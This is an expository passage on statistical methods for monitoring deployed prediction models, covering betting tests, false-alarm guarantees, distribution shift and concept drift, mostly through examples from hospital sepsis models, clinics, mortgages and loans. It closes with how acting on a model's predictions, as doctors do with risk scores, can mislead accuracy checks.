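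False alarms are rare because they require at least one of the two bounds to be wrong. If both bounds are correct, Lₜ is below the current loss and U is above the original loss. So if the current loss exceeds the original loss by no more than the tolerance, Lₜ is below U plus the tolerance and there is no alarm. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

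This caution has a drawback that collecting more outcomes cannot remove. Suppose a model made errors on 10% of 1,000 cases before deployment, with a margin of 2.5 points, and the hospital tolerates a rise of five points. The alarm limit is then 17.5%. If the error rate rises to 16%, it exceeds what the hospital tolerates, but the monitor will probably never raise an alarm. Only a larger set of cases from before deployment would bring the limit closer to 15%.

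When the data keep changing, the method tracks the average loss since deployment, so a long good record hides a recent failure. If the same model errs on 10% of its first 10,000 patients and 30% of those after, its average error rate takes about 3,300 more patients to pass 15% and 6,000 to reach 17.5%.

The choice of loss matters especially for a predictor of risks. Even a perfectly calibrated prediction of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for patients at 10% risk and 0.21 for patients at 30%. If a hospital starts to admit sicker patients, the Brier score can rise enough to trigger an alarm even though every predicted probability is right. To check whether the probabilities are right, an overseer should bet against each patient's predicted risk, as in Wald's test.

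The 2022 experiments used simulated data and standard collections of small images. In one, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits, then fed it distorted ones in batches of 50 and tested for a ten-point rise in its error rate. Clean digits caused no rise. The only distortion that was consistently harmful was shifting the digit within the image, though it arguably looks the mildest to a person. In another experiment, they added fog to photographs at three strengths, and only the thickest was consistently harmful. These experiments showed that the method could tell harmful shifts from harmless ones when researchers created the shift and knew every correct answer.

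They also ran a rival method that uses betting to test whether the data come from one unchanging source. It behaved much the same whether a slow drift was harmless or harmful, and sharp drifts were the only ones it caught consistently. It also missed a harmful shift that was present from the first case, because the data did not change after that.

In medicine, such tests are still mostly proposed rather than used. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools. They want hospitals to set the tolerance at the smallest drop in performance that matters clinically. The main obstacle, they say, is that true outcomes are often late, expensive to obtain or missing.

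### Too few outcomes

Two recent methods try to monitor a predictor using fewer outcomes. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) covers models that adjust themselves to new data as they run, without seeing any true answers. Such a model can handle a shift in the data for longer than a fixed one, but it can also collapse and give the same answer to every input. Because the model keeps changing, the monitor compares the average loss of all the versions so far with the loss of the original.

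Since there are no true answers, the researchers use the model's own uncertainty instead. They count how often it exceeds a threshold, subtract the rate at which the original model was uncertain but right, and derive a lower bound on the loss. Roughly, the bound is valid only if the model is not uncertain but right more often than it was originally, or if cases in which it is confident but wrong are common enough to offset the increase.

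In tests on heavily distorted photographs, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for every adaptation method. It raised no alarm on undistorted photographs, or on satellite images where errors increased but stayed within the tolerance. It also raised an alarm when the researchers deliberately made a model collapse. But uncertainty was a poor guide for models that adapt only their last layer, so the researchers had to use another measure. They concede that nobody can check the assumption without true answers.

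Risk scores can become inaccurate without any change in the model's uncertainty. If 12% of the patients given a 12% risk of sepsis used to develop it and now 18% do, the model is still as uncertain as before. A monitor that tracks only that uncertainty cannot detect the change, however many patients it covers.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, keep a few true answers and add many guesses from a second model. In the basic version, the estimated loss is

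average loss on the unchecked cases, using guessed answers
+ (average true loss − average loss using guessed answers) on the checked cases.

Suppose the guessed answers imply an error rate of 14% on 1,500 unchecked cases. On 100 checked cases, they imply 15%, but the true rate is 18%. The guesses are three points too low on the checked cases, so we add three points to the 14% and estimate 17%. This correction removes the bias on average however poor the second model's guesses are, though worse guesses make the estimate noisier. The method can also use past cases to set how much weight the guesses get. The resulting estimate then goes into the comparison of bounds that Podkopaev and Ramdas devised.

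The guarantee holds only if the loss has a fixed maximum, every round includes at least one true answer, and checked and unchecked cases come from the same population. A hospital, for example, would therefore have to choose at random which patients to follow up. If it used whichever outcomes happened to be on file, the correction could be wrong.

The researchers gave the monitor one true answer and 15 guesses per step, and allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. The table shows the approximate step at which each event occurred.

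| Task | Loss passes the limit | Alarm with guesses added | Alarm with true answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying increasingly noisy images | 600 | 760 | 800 |
| A small language model answering harder questions | 280 | 500 | 530 |

On the images, a monitor with no true answers raised no alarm in the period studied. Better guesses shortened the delay in the question-answering task, where the average time to an alarm fell from 509 steps with the weakest second model to 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. Compared with using true answers alone, adding guesses gave a modest gain, cutting the delay by about a fifth in the first task and an eighth in the second. Guessing is also easier in these tasks than in a hospital. A stronger model can often answer a question that a weaker one gets wrong, but a second model asked whether a patient will develop sepsis is also only making a prediction,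 unless it can read in the patient's notes what later happened.

### A false alarm once in a lifetime, or once in a while

The tests above limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Control charts limit how often false alarms occur, through the average run length. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, set out both definitions. If τ is the time of the first alarm and nothing ever changes, lifetime control requires

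P(τ is finite) ≤ α,

while run-length control requires

E[τ] ≥ A, where E is the average.

A lifetime limit of 5% and an average run length of 20 months both correspond to an alarm limit of 20, but they allow very different numbers of false alarms. If each of the 731 hospitals with Epic's sepsis model ran a monitor with a 5% lifetime limit and the model worked perfectly, there would be at most about 37 false alarms in total. With an average run length of exactly 20 months, there would be about 37 every month.

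Run-length control also does little to restrict when false alarms occur. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) points out that a false alarm can still be certain eventually, and much more likely at some times than at others. A monitor that raised a false alarm on its first day in half of all hospitals, and after 40 months in the rest, would still average 20 months before a false alarm. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) therefore adds limits on the chance of a false alarm by any fixed date. The method of Saha and Ramdas meets such a limit, because its chance of a false alarm within the first m cases is at most m/A.

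Lifetime control gives a stronger guarantee but detects failures more slowly, especially when they begin late. In the sepsis example, a bettor who starts at deployment needs about 200 patients to reach £20 if the predictor is wrong from the start. If the predictor is right for the first 1,000 patients, the bettor loses almost all their money on them and then needs about 1,100 more patients to reach £20. A CUSUM avoids this delay by resetting at zero, which amounts to giving the bettor new money after every losing streak, but this removes the lifetime guarantee.

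There are two better ways to prepare for a late failure. One is to divide the original £1 among many bettors who start at different times. The other is to give a new bettor a full £1 at every patient and raise an alarm when their total wealth reaches a much higher limit. These are rough delays for the same error, ignoring the help that neighbouring bettors give one another:

| Method | Promise about false alarms | Patients from failure to alarm |
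|---|---|---|
| One bettor from deployment | at most 5% ever | 200 if wrong from the start, 1,100 if wrong after 1,000 patients |
| £1 divided equally among 10,000 starting points | at most 5% ever | 810 |
| A new £1 at every patient, alarm at £10,000 | at least 10,000 patients on average | 610 |

The second method runs out of bettors after 10,000 patients. Saha and Ramdas avoid this by shrinking the stakes slowly forever. The extra delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the failure. They also show that if the overseer does not know beforehand what normal data look like, every method with lifetime control has some chance of never noticing a change, so its average delay is infinite. Shekhar and Ramdas found a similar contrast between lifetime and run-length control. The delay of a simple method with lifetime control grew roughly with the square root of the time before a late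 change. The average delay of their run-length method, which also builds intervals backwards from the newest case, stayed below a limit that did not depend on that time.

The third method improves on an older one by the statistician Gary Lorden, which started a new test at every step and raised an alarm when any single test reached the limit. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) explains that adding up the evidence from all the tests is quicker, because no test has to reach the limit alone. No method can do much better in general. Even an overseer who knew both the old and the new distribution would face a delay that grows like log(A) divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022).

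The choice between a lifetime limit on false alarms and run-length control depends on what follows an alarm. If an alarm takes a model out of service across a country, a lifetime limit makes sense. If it leads to a ten-minute check of the data supply, a hospital can accept a false alarm every year or two in return for earlier warnings. Schirmer and colleagues suggest run-length control for uses of their method where a late alarm is worse than a false one.

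### Two kinds of alarm on the same mortgages

Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, ran both kinds of monitor on models that predict which American homeowners will pay off their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many borrowers refinance at once, so early repayments can far exceed the forecast even if the model still picks out the right borrowers. Xu therefore takes each month's number of early repayments as given and examines only which loans were repaid early. The intercept of the calibration line then cancels out, leaving only the slope.

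The data cover 1.3 million loans from the mortgage company Freddie Mac, with 20,000 monitored each month. One model was retrained every January, and another was left unchanged from 2015. From January 2016 to August 2025, a test with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm checked whether each model's slope had fallen below a tolerated minimum. It raised no alarm for either model. A second rule, designed to run for at least 20 months on average before a false alarm, checked whether the slope had changed at all. It signalled a fall for the unchanged model in April 2018 and a rise for the retrained one in August 2019.

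These results are compatible, because a slope can change and still stay above the minimum. The method guarantees at least 20 months between false alarms, but the actual gap can be much longer, so an alarm after 28 months can still be evidence of a change. When Xu simulated the frozen model's 116 months with a constant slope, fewer than 2% of the runs raised an alarm.

Xu also tested how informative monthly AUC is by simulating it with a constant slope. The simulations reproduced 70% of the variance in the retrained model's monthly AUC from 2016 on (uncertainty range 48% to 100%). An overseer who investigated every dip would therefore mostly be investigating chance variation and changes in the mix of loans.

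### When the guarantee does not apply

All these limits on false alarms depend on assumptions about the data. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) tested a betting monitor on forecasts of, for example, electricity use, road traffic and weather. Its 5% limit on false alarms holds if the forecast errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. On artificial data with this property, at most one run in 60 raised an alarm. On the real data, all 135 runs raised an alarm, whereas the limit would have allowed about seven.

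Some of the real data may have drifted, so some of the alarms may have been correct. But Han and Qu also ran the whole system on artificial data without drift, and all 60 runs raised an alarm. Successive forecast errors resembled one another, partly because each forecast covered 96 steps and overlapped almost entirely with the next. Monitors that used run-length control instead also raised alarms in all 135 runs.

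The alarms did damage because each one automatically made the software that corrected the forecasts adapt more aggressively. During one disturbance in the weather data, this made the error about 12 times as large as it was without the monitor.

Hospital data can break the assumptions too. Podkopaev and Ramdas assume independent cases, as do Zhang and colleagues, but an outbreak of infection would violate this. The bets of Timans and colleagues rely on a weaker assumption, that the expected loss stays within the limit given everything that has happened so far. Even then, the order of the outcomes matters. A hospital may confirm sepsis within hours but learn only at discharge that a patient never developed it. If it settles each bet as soon as the outcome is known, it settles the bets on septic patients first, and the bettor wins too often at the start.

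Han and Qu recommend running the monitor exactly as installed on data in which nothing has changed, and publishing the number of alarms next to the theoretical limit.

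## What can be detected before the outcomes are known?

The tests described so far compare predictions with outcomes, and outcomes are often late. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the wait at 30 to 180 days for fraud and one to three years for consumer loans. A lender who waits for defaults before checking whether its credit scores are accurate could approve the wrong people for years. But the lender has every applicant's details and score on the day of the application, so many operators monitor those instead. They can spot a broken data feed within a day. They will also get alarms about harmless changes, and they will miss any change in who defaults that doesn't alter the pattern of details and scores.

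### Three changes at one clinic

Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients a month and predicts pneumonia only from whether the patient has a cough. A hundred patients have pneumonia, and 80 of them cough. Of the other 900, 180 cough. So 260 patients cough, and 31% of them have pneumonia, compared with 3% of those who don't cough. The predictor gives exactly these two risks. The clinic learns the true diagnoses months later.

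In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but each input still carries the same risk. The clinic might start to serve a district where twice as many patients cough, for the same reasons as before. In a label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, but patients with the illness look the same as before, and so do patients without it. During an epidemic, pneumonia might double to 200 cases, while 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of the others still cough. In concept drift, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. As many patients might cough as before, but with pneumonia replacing colds as the cause of many coughs.

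| | Patients who cough | Coughing patients with pneumonia | Risk the predictor gives them | All pneumonia cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 260 | 80 (31%) | 31% | 100 |
| Covariate shift | 520 | 160 (31%) | 31% | 173 |
| Label shift | 320 | 160 (50%) | 31% | 200 |
| Concept drift | 260 | 130 (50%) | 31% | 150 |

The predictor is still right after the covariate shift and badly wrong after the other two changes. Until the diagnoses arrive, the clinic knows only how many patients cough and what risks the predictor assigned them. Both of those changes alter how likely a coughing patient is to be ill, but a label shift also alters how many patients cough. Dolin and colleagues therefore use "concept drift" only for changes that leave the distribution of inputs as it was, and this section does the same.

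### Measuring how far the data have moved

Banks compare current applicants with those on whom they built a scorecard. Their usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). The bank sorts applicants into bands by score, or by one input such as income, and adds up over the bands

(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share).

Here is an invented example:

| Predicted risk of default | Old share | New share | Contribution |
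|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 40% | 25% | 0.07 |
| 5% to 15% | 40% | 45% | 0.01 |
| Over 15% | 20% | 30% | 0.04 |
| **PSI** | | | **0.12** |

A common rule of thumb, which Solozobov cites, treats a PSI above 0.2 as drift, so under that rule this bank would do nothing. But if the average risks in the three bands are 3%, 10% and 25%, the bank should now expect 12.75% of applicants to default instead of 10.2%. The rule also ignores sample size. With ten equal bands, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18 when each sample has 100 applicants and about 0.002 when each has 10,000.

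The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does account for sample size, and it needs no bands. It compares the shares of old and new cases below every possible value and takes the largest gap. In the table, 40% of old applicants and 25% of new ones have a risk under 5%, so the gap is at least 15 percentage points. With 1,000 applicants in each sample, a gap of about 6 points is significant at the 5% level. With a million in each, 0.2 points is enough, and hardly any real population is that stable. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues, in which every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in practice.

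Both measures handle one variable at a time. They miss a change in how variables go together, for instance if the old and the heavy used to be different patients and are now the same ones. A kernel distance compares all the variables at once. It starts from a function k that measures how similar two cases are, from 1 for identical cases down to 0 for very different ones. The squared distance, known as the maximum mean discrepancy, is

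average k between two old cases + average k between two new cases − 2 × average k between an old case and a new one.

If old and new cases come from the same source, an old case resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, so the measured difference between the two sets is about zero. To find out how large a difference chance could produce, the analyst pools the cases, splits them at random into two sets and recalculates. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues did this 999 times for each comparison of 200 old and 200 new X-rays in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (2026).

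Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If it does no better than guessing on cases held back from its training, it has found no difference. If it does better, an analyst can use its output to estimate the predictor's current performance from old outcomes, a method called importance weighting. Suppose the two samples are equally large and the classifier gives a certain kind of case a 75% chance of being new. Such cases are then about three times as common as they were, so the analyst counts each old case of that kind three times. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses importance weighting with such a classifier. The method assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes has stayed the same.

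Some teams also chart how much importance the model assigns to each input. Feng and colleagues warn against overinterpreting these charts. If the average importance of blood pressure rises, more patients have values that the model gives weight to, but blood pressure may have become a worse predictor of the outcome.

### Counting cases without diagnosing them

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January, the model labels 5% of patients as positive. Under one assumption, the clinic can work out how common pneumonia has really become without any new diagnoses.

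The assumption is label shift: sick patients look as sick patients did before, and healthy ones as healthy ones did. The predictor's output depends on the illness only through the inputs, so it must flag the same share of each group as before. In the clinic above, let a cough count as a flag. Old records show that 80% of patients with pneumonia cough and 20% of the others do. If q is the unknown share with pneumonia, the share who cough is

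0.8q + 0.2(1 − q).

In the epidemic, 32% of patients cough, so q = (0.32 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 20%, which is the true rate. The odds of pneumonia across all patients have risen from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so the clinic can correct its predictions by multiplying a coughing patient's odds by 2.25. This raises the predicted risk from 31% to 50%, which is also the correct figure.

With more than two possible outcomes, the same reasoning gives a set of linear equations. Lipton and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the truth as data accumulate, even if the predictor is biased or badly calibrated, provided the old data contain every outcome and the equations have a unique solution. A poor predictor still makes the estimate noisy. Dividing by 0.6 turns an error of 1.5 points in the share who cough into 2.5 points in q. If 30% of the sick and 20% of the healthy coughed, the divisor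 would be 0.1 and the same error would become 15 points. Epidemiologists had published a forerunner of the method in 1966.

An alternative, which *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) traces to Saerens and colleagues, uses the probabilities themselves. The analyst averages the predicted risks, treats the average as the new prevalence, adjusts every risk to match, and repeats. In the epidemic, the first average is 12%, and repeating the steps raises it to 20%. This method requires predictions that were well calibrated on the old data.

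Both methods fail if the assumption is false, and the inputs don't show whether it is. After the covariate shift in the table, 52% of patients cough, so the first method would estimate that 53% have pneumonia when only 17% do. After the concept drift, it would still estimate 10% when the true figure is 15%. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) reports no known method designed to estimate prevalence under concept drift. The 32% of patients who cough in the epidemic could also be the result of a covariate shift, in which case only about 12% would have pneumonia.

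Choosing between the two readings requires knowing what causes what. Diseases cause symptoms, so label shift is a reasonable assumption when diagnosing a disease from symptoms. It is harder to defend when predicting whether a loan applicant will default, because the applicant's income and debts help cause the default.

A few outcomes can show whether a proposed correction is an improvement. In *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*, Choi (2026) fixes the correction in advance and bets on it against the old predictions as outcomes arrive, with the same £20 limit as in the betting tests described earlier. For the clinic, confirming the corrected risks would take about 85 diagnosed patients. Success shows that the corrected risks predict better than the old ones, but not that the correction is exactly the right size. Choi tested the method only in simulations.

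### The change that inputs cannot show

No detector that uses only inputs and scores can detect pure concept drift, which leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged. The scores are computed from the inputs, so any statistic the detector uses depends only on the inputs, and its distribution doesn't change either. An alarm is therefore exactly as likely after the drift as before it.

At the clinic, 260 patients have a cough before the drift and 260 after it, so a monitor with a 5% monthly false alarm rate has a 5% chance of raising an alarm in the first month of the drift, the same as in a month without drift. More patients, more inputs or a better test would not change that chance.

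Solozobov demonstrated this on 1.37 million loans that the American company Lending Club issued between 2008 and 2018. A simple model trained on the 2008 loans scored all the later ones, and four monitors tracked the inputs, the scores and the model's confidence. Solozobov then reversed the recorded outcomes of up to 25% of the loans in a year without changing the inputs, and every monitor gave the same reading as before. The proof guarantees this result, so the experiment mainly confirms that no outcomes had leaked into the monitors. In a second comparison, which is more useful in practice, Solozobov added noise to borrowers' incomes and debts, once with the true outcomes and once with up to 20% of them reversed. The readings were identical in both cases. When the inputs and their relation to the outcomes change together, a monitor can raise an alarm about the inputs, but the alarm is no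 stronger than if only the inputs had changed.

Even on the loans without added noise, the PSI of the inputs was above 0.5 in every year from 2009, and all four monitors stayed over their limits from 2012. The readings also did not track the default rate. The PSI of the scores was 1.03 in 2013 and 0.82 in 2017, while the share of loans that defaulted rose from 16% to 27%. This is a harsh test, because most lenders would have replaced a 2008 model long before 2017. Solozobov also reports that the size of the readings can distinguish the added noise from natural drift, but this required the same loans with and without the noise, and a working lender has only one version of the data.

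Pure concept drift matters in practice because the variables that drive it are often missing from the data. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) reports that changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes are common in tabular data, which most risk scores are built from, and gives missing variables as a likely reason. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives an example from debt collection, where inflation or higher interest rates can make customers less able to pay while the scorecard remains stable.

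Monitors can also miss changes that are present in the data, because they reduce each case to a few numbers. In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) constructed a large shift in two related variables that left a betting monitor's statistic unchanged. The averages of both variables moved, but the effects on the statistic cancelled out. Badea and colleagues found the same weakness in a monitor that summarised each X-ray in 64 numbers. When they altered the images' internal representation only in ways that the summary discarded, none of six tests raised an alarm.

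The remedy for pure concept drift is to obtain some outcomes. Solozobov recommends periodic audits with known outcomes. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate clinical AI, recommends using signals from inputs and scores and also periodically revalidating on new patients.

### Alarms without harm

The opposite error is to raise an alarm about a change that leaves the predictions as good as before. To study this error, researchers need a change whose effect is known. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) points out that researchers usually don't know when real data drifted, so they tend to introduce the change themselves.

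Badea and colleagues made harmless changes to the internal numbers of two chest X-ray models, designed to leave the models' scores unchanged. Each model turns an image into 1,024 numbers, and its final layer computes each score as a weighted sum of them. If a score were simply a + b, raising a by 1 and lowering b by 1 would leave it the same. The researchers made the equivalent change to all 1,024 numbers, at three strengths in each model. A kernel test on the internal numbers raised an alarm all six times, even though the scores had not changed. A kernel test on the scores raised no alarms.

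They then distorted the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring, darkening and rotating them. Across both models, the test on internal numbers raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the test on scores in 52%. On clean images, each raised an alarm in one or two of 30 trials. The best predictor of how much the Brier score would worsen under a new kind of distortion was how far the average probabilities had moved. Its typical error was 0.007, half that of a baseline that always predicted the average damage. Signals from the internal numbers did no better than the baseline, even though the test on those numbers detected distortion more often.

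Part of this advantage is built in, because the Brier score is calculated from the same probabilities. A signal from the internal numbers best predicted a fall in AUC. The two models also had AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the minimum of 0.75 that the researchers had set in advance. But two better models of different designs also kept their scores when the researchers made the harmless alterations, and again only the internal test raised an alarm.

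Whether a shift in the data causes harm also depends on the model. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) illustrates how the same shift can have opposite effects on two classifiers that learned from different features of the same data. A test on inputs alone would raise the same alarm for both classifiers, even if the shift harmed only one.

The arrival of COVID-19 provided a real data shift with a known date. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, analysed 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after the virus appeared, from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. They ran a kernel test on a compressed version of each image combined with the outputs of a model that predicts 14 findings. The test detected the first wave after a delay, while the model's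 average AUC hardly changed.

Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift. An overseer who cares about the predictions could equally conclude that drift is an unreliable sign of worse performance. The alarm was still a good reason to check how the model handled COVID-19 patients, because an average AUC over 14 listed findings is a poor measure of performance on a new disease, and a model might classify X-rays that show one as normal. But the alarm was not evidence that the model had failed on the findings it was built for.

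Such a test can need thousands of cases. In the same study, when the researchers artificially raised the share of male patients, samples of 500 images never gave a significant result, and samples of 4,000 gave one only after a 40% increase. A large radiology provider might take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one might need months. The test's sensitivity also varied in ways the researchers could not explain. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but an increase in patients over 65 had to reach 30% before the test detected it.

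An alarm can still be useful if it leads to a check or an update. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* describes a monitor that did not use outcomes and was run on data from 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. The monitor detected shifts in demographics, hospital type, source of admission and important laboratory tests. Updating the model when drift appeared significantly improved its performance during the pandemic.

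### Predicting where the errors are

A monitor that responds only to harmful shifts needs an estimate of which cases the predictor gets wrong. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model on old cases to predict the size of the predictor's error. Their method then compares bounds on the error, as Podkopaev and Ramdas had done, but uses predicted errors instead of observed ones.

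The second model is usually inaccurate, so the method relies on it only to separate cases with large errors from the rest. Suppose it marks 20% of the old cases as likely large errors, and outcomes show that 16% of all old cases were marked correctly and 4% were marked falsely. After deployment it marks 30%. Subtracting the 4 points of false marks leaves at least 26% with large errors, up from 16%. The monitor raises an alarm once the increase exceeds the margins of uncertainty.

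The subtraction is valid only if false marks have not become more common, which nobody can check without outcomes. If this condition holds, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit.

Amoukou and colleagues tested this on thousands of artificial shifts in four datasets, including house prices and credit applications. They trained each model with most of one subgroup left out, then gradually let that subgroup back in. The monitor caught 83% of the shifts that the same test would have caught with true outcomes, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors caught 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. In a more natural test, they trained a model for each US state to predict from 2014 census data whether a person earned over $50,000, then applied each model to other states and later years. The monitor caught 48% of the harmful shifts, compared with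 1% for averaging. It caught them about 430 cases after they began, on average, and 2% of its alarms were false.

These are good results for a monitor that works without outcomes, but the predicted errors are calculated from the inputs, so the two-line proof applies to them as well. The method works when the kinds of cases the predictor was already bad at become more common. If coughing patients used to be easy to predict and have become hard, the second model will still mark them as easy.

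### A changed population or a broken table

Even a real and harmful shift in the inputs can call for different repairs depending on its cause. Leest and colleagues use the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. One week, recorded listening falls sharply. People may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or the software may have failed to match some users to their listening records and filled in zeros, as happened with the families' histories in Allegheny. Those users are listening as much as before and are no more likely to leave. The inputs can look the same in both cases, but the first may call for retraining the model and the second for fixing the data supply.

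The distinction also affects any estimate of the model's performance. Leest and colleagues simulated both problems and tried two standard methods. Importance weighting assumes that the population has changed. Optimal transport matches new records to old ones and carries over the old outcomes, which in effect assumes that the records have changed but the people have not. The table gives each method's average error in estimating the F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the positive predictive value with the share of leavers the model catches.

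| What really changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the rows lost their activity data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well when its assumption was true, but when that assumption was false, the operator would have done better to presume that nothing had happened than to rely on the method.

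Leest and colleagues separate the two causes using records that the data software can keep about itself, such as whether a match succeeded, how old a table is and which version of a formula produced a value. If these records show that 50% of matches now fail, the analyst makes 50% of matches fail in old data with known outcomes. The analyst then reweights the old cases to resemble current users, using only variables that the fault did not touch, and runs the model on the result. With missing data in the streaming example, the estimates of the model's accuracy were off by an average of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change.

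The same procedure can show which repair to make first. In a simulated twelve-week run with five faults, a failed match affected many users in week 6, but fixing it would have helped little, and a changed payment code mattered more. In week 12, restoring an out-of-date activity table would have lowered the F1 score. Engineers who ranked alarms by the size of the shift would have started with the wrong fault.

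All these faults were artificial, and in the main experiments the researchers assumed that the operator had already identified them. The method also depends on past outcomes still predicting new ones. In week 8, the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled from the week before and the model's performance fell sharply, even without the added faults. The estimate did not show this drop in performance, and Leest and colleagues could not establish what caused the drop. An operator relying on the estimate would have learned of it only when the outcomes arrived 37 days later.

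## How can a predictor be judged when people act on its predictions?

A hospital buys a sepsis model so that its doctors will treat patients sooner. If the treatment works, many of the patients with high scores never develop sepsis, and the model seems to have exaggerated their risk. Waiting for the outcomes does not show whether the model was accurate, because its predictions changed them. Researchers call this effect *performativity*. Most medical risk scores are performative because doctors act on them, whereas a forecast of rain does not make rain more or less likely.

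### A correct model that looks wrong

Suppose a model correctly estimates that each of 100 patients has a 40% risk of septic shock under usual care, so 40 of them would go into shock without extra treatment. Doctors see the scores and give all 100 an extra treatment that halves the risk, so only 20 go into shock. A control chart designed to detect a halving of the odds, with the limit of 4.5 used earlier, would raise an alarm after roughly 50 such patients, although nothing is wrong with the model.

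Now suppose a more dangerous infection spreads and the risk without extra treatment rises to 80%. The model still predicts 40%, and the treatment still halves the risk, so 40 of every 100 patients go into shock, as predicted. The model now understates the untreated risk by half, and no chart that compares its predictions with outcomes will show the error.

| Risk without extra treatment | Extra treatment | Events predicted | Events observed | The model looks | The model is |
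|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | none | 40 | 40 | right | right |
| 40% | all patients | 40 | 20 | wrong | right |
| 80% | all patients | 40 | 40 | right | wrong |

The false alarm in the second row can lead to harm if the hospital responds by recalibrating the model to predict 20% for these patients. If doctors give the extra treatment only when the prediction is above 30%, they will stop giving it to these patients, and 40 will go into shock instead of 20.

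Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, argue that the models that lead to the most effective treatment may end up with the lowest measured accuracy. They suggest recording how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations, because a fall in accuracy may be a good sign if clinicians usually follow them. This record would help a hospital interpret the second row of the table, but not the third, where accuracy does not fall.

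The example works only because it states which risk the 40% refers to. A real model of this kind is TREWS, a sepsis warning system that estimates a patient's chance of septic shock under standard care alone. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that TREWS reduced hospital deaths by making high-risk patients more likely to receive antibiotics. Nobody knows what would have happened to those patients without the antibiotics, so the outcome TREWS predicts is missing for many of the patients whose predictions mattered most.

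### A harmful model that looks right

If a treatment is scarce or has severe side effects, doctors may withhold it from patients with a bad prognosis and keep it for those who are likely to do well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can harm patients without lowering a model's AUC.

In their example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it was helping.

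These invented figures show what happens to the AUC:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, of 100 with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Alive at six months, of 100 with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the AUC improves because the two groups now differ more. In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1 even when treatment effects were in a reasonable range.

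A change in AUC can be good or bad news depending on who received the treatment before and who receives it now:

| Treated before | Treated now | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only patients with a good prognosis | harm | benefit |
| No one | Only patients with a good prognosis | benefit | harm |
| Everyone | Only patients at high risk | benefit | harm |
| No one | Only patients at high risk | harm | benefit |

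The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row. The table assumes that the model uses a single yes-or-no characteristic, the mix of patients stays the same, and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. Few hospitals meet these conditions. But if the AUC is ambiguous even in this simple case, an overseer cannot expect it to be clearer in a real ward.

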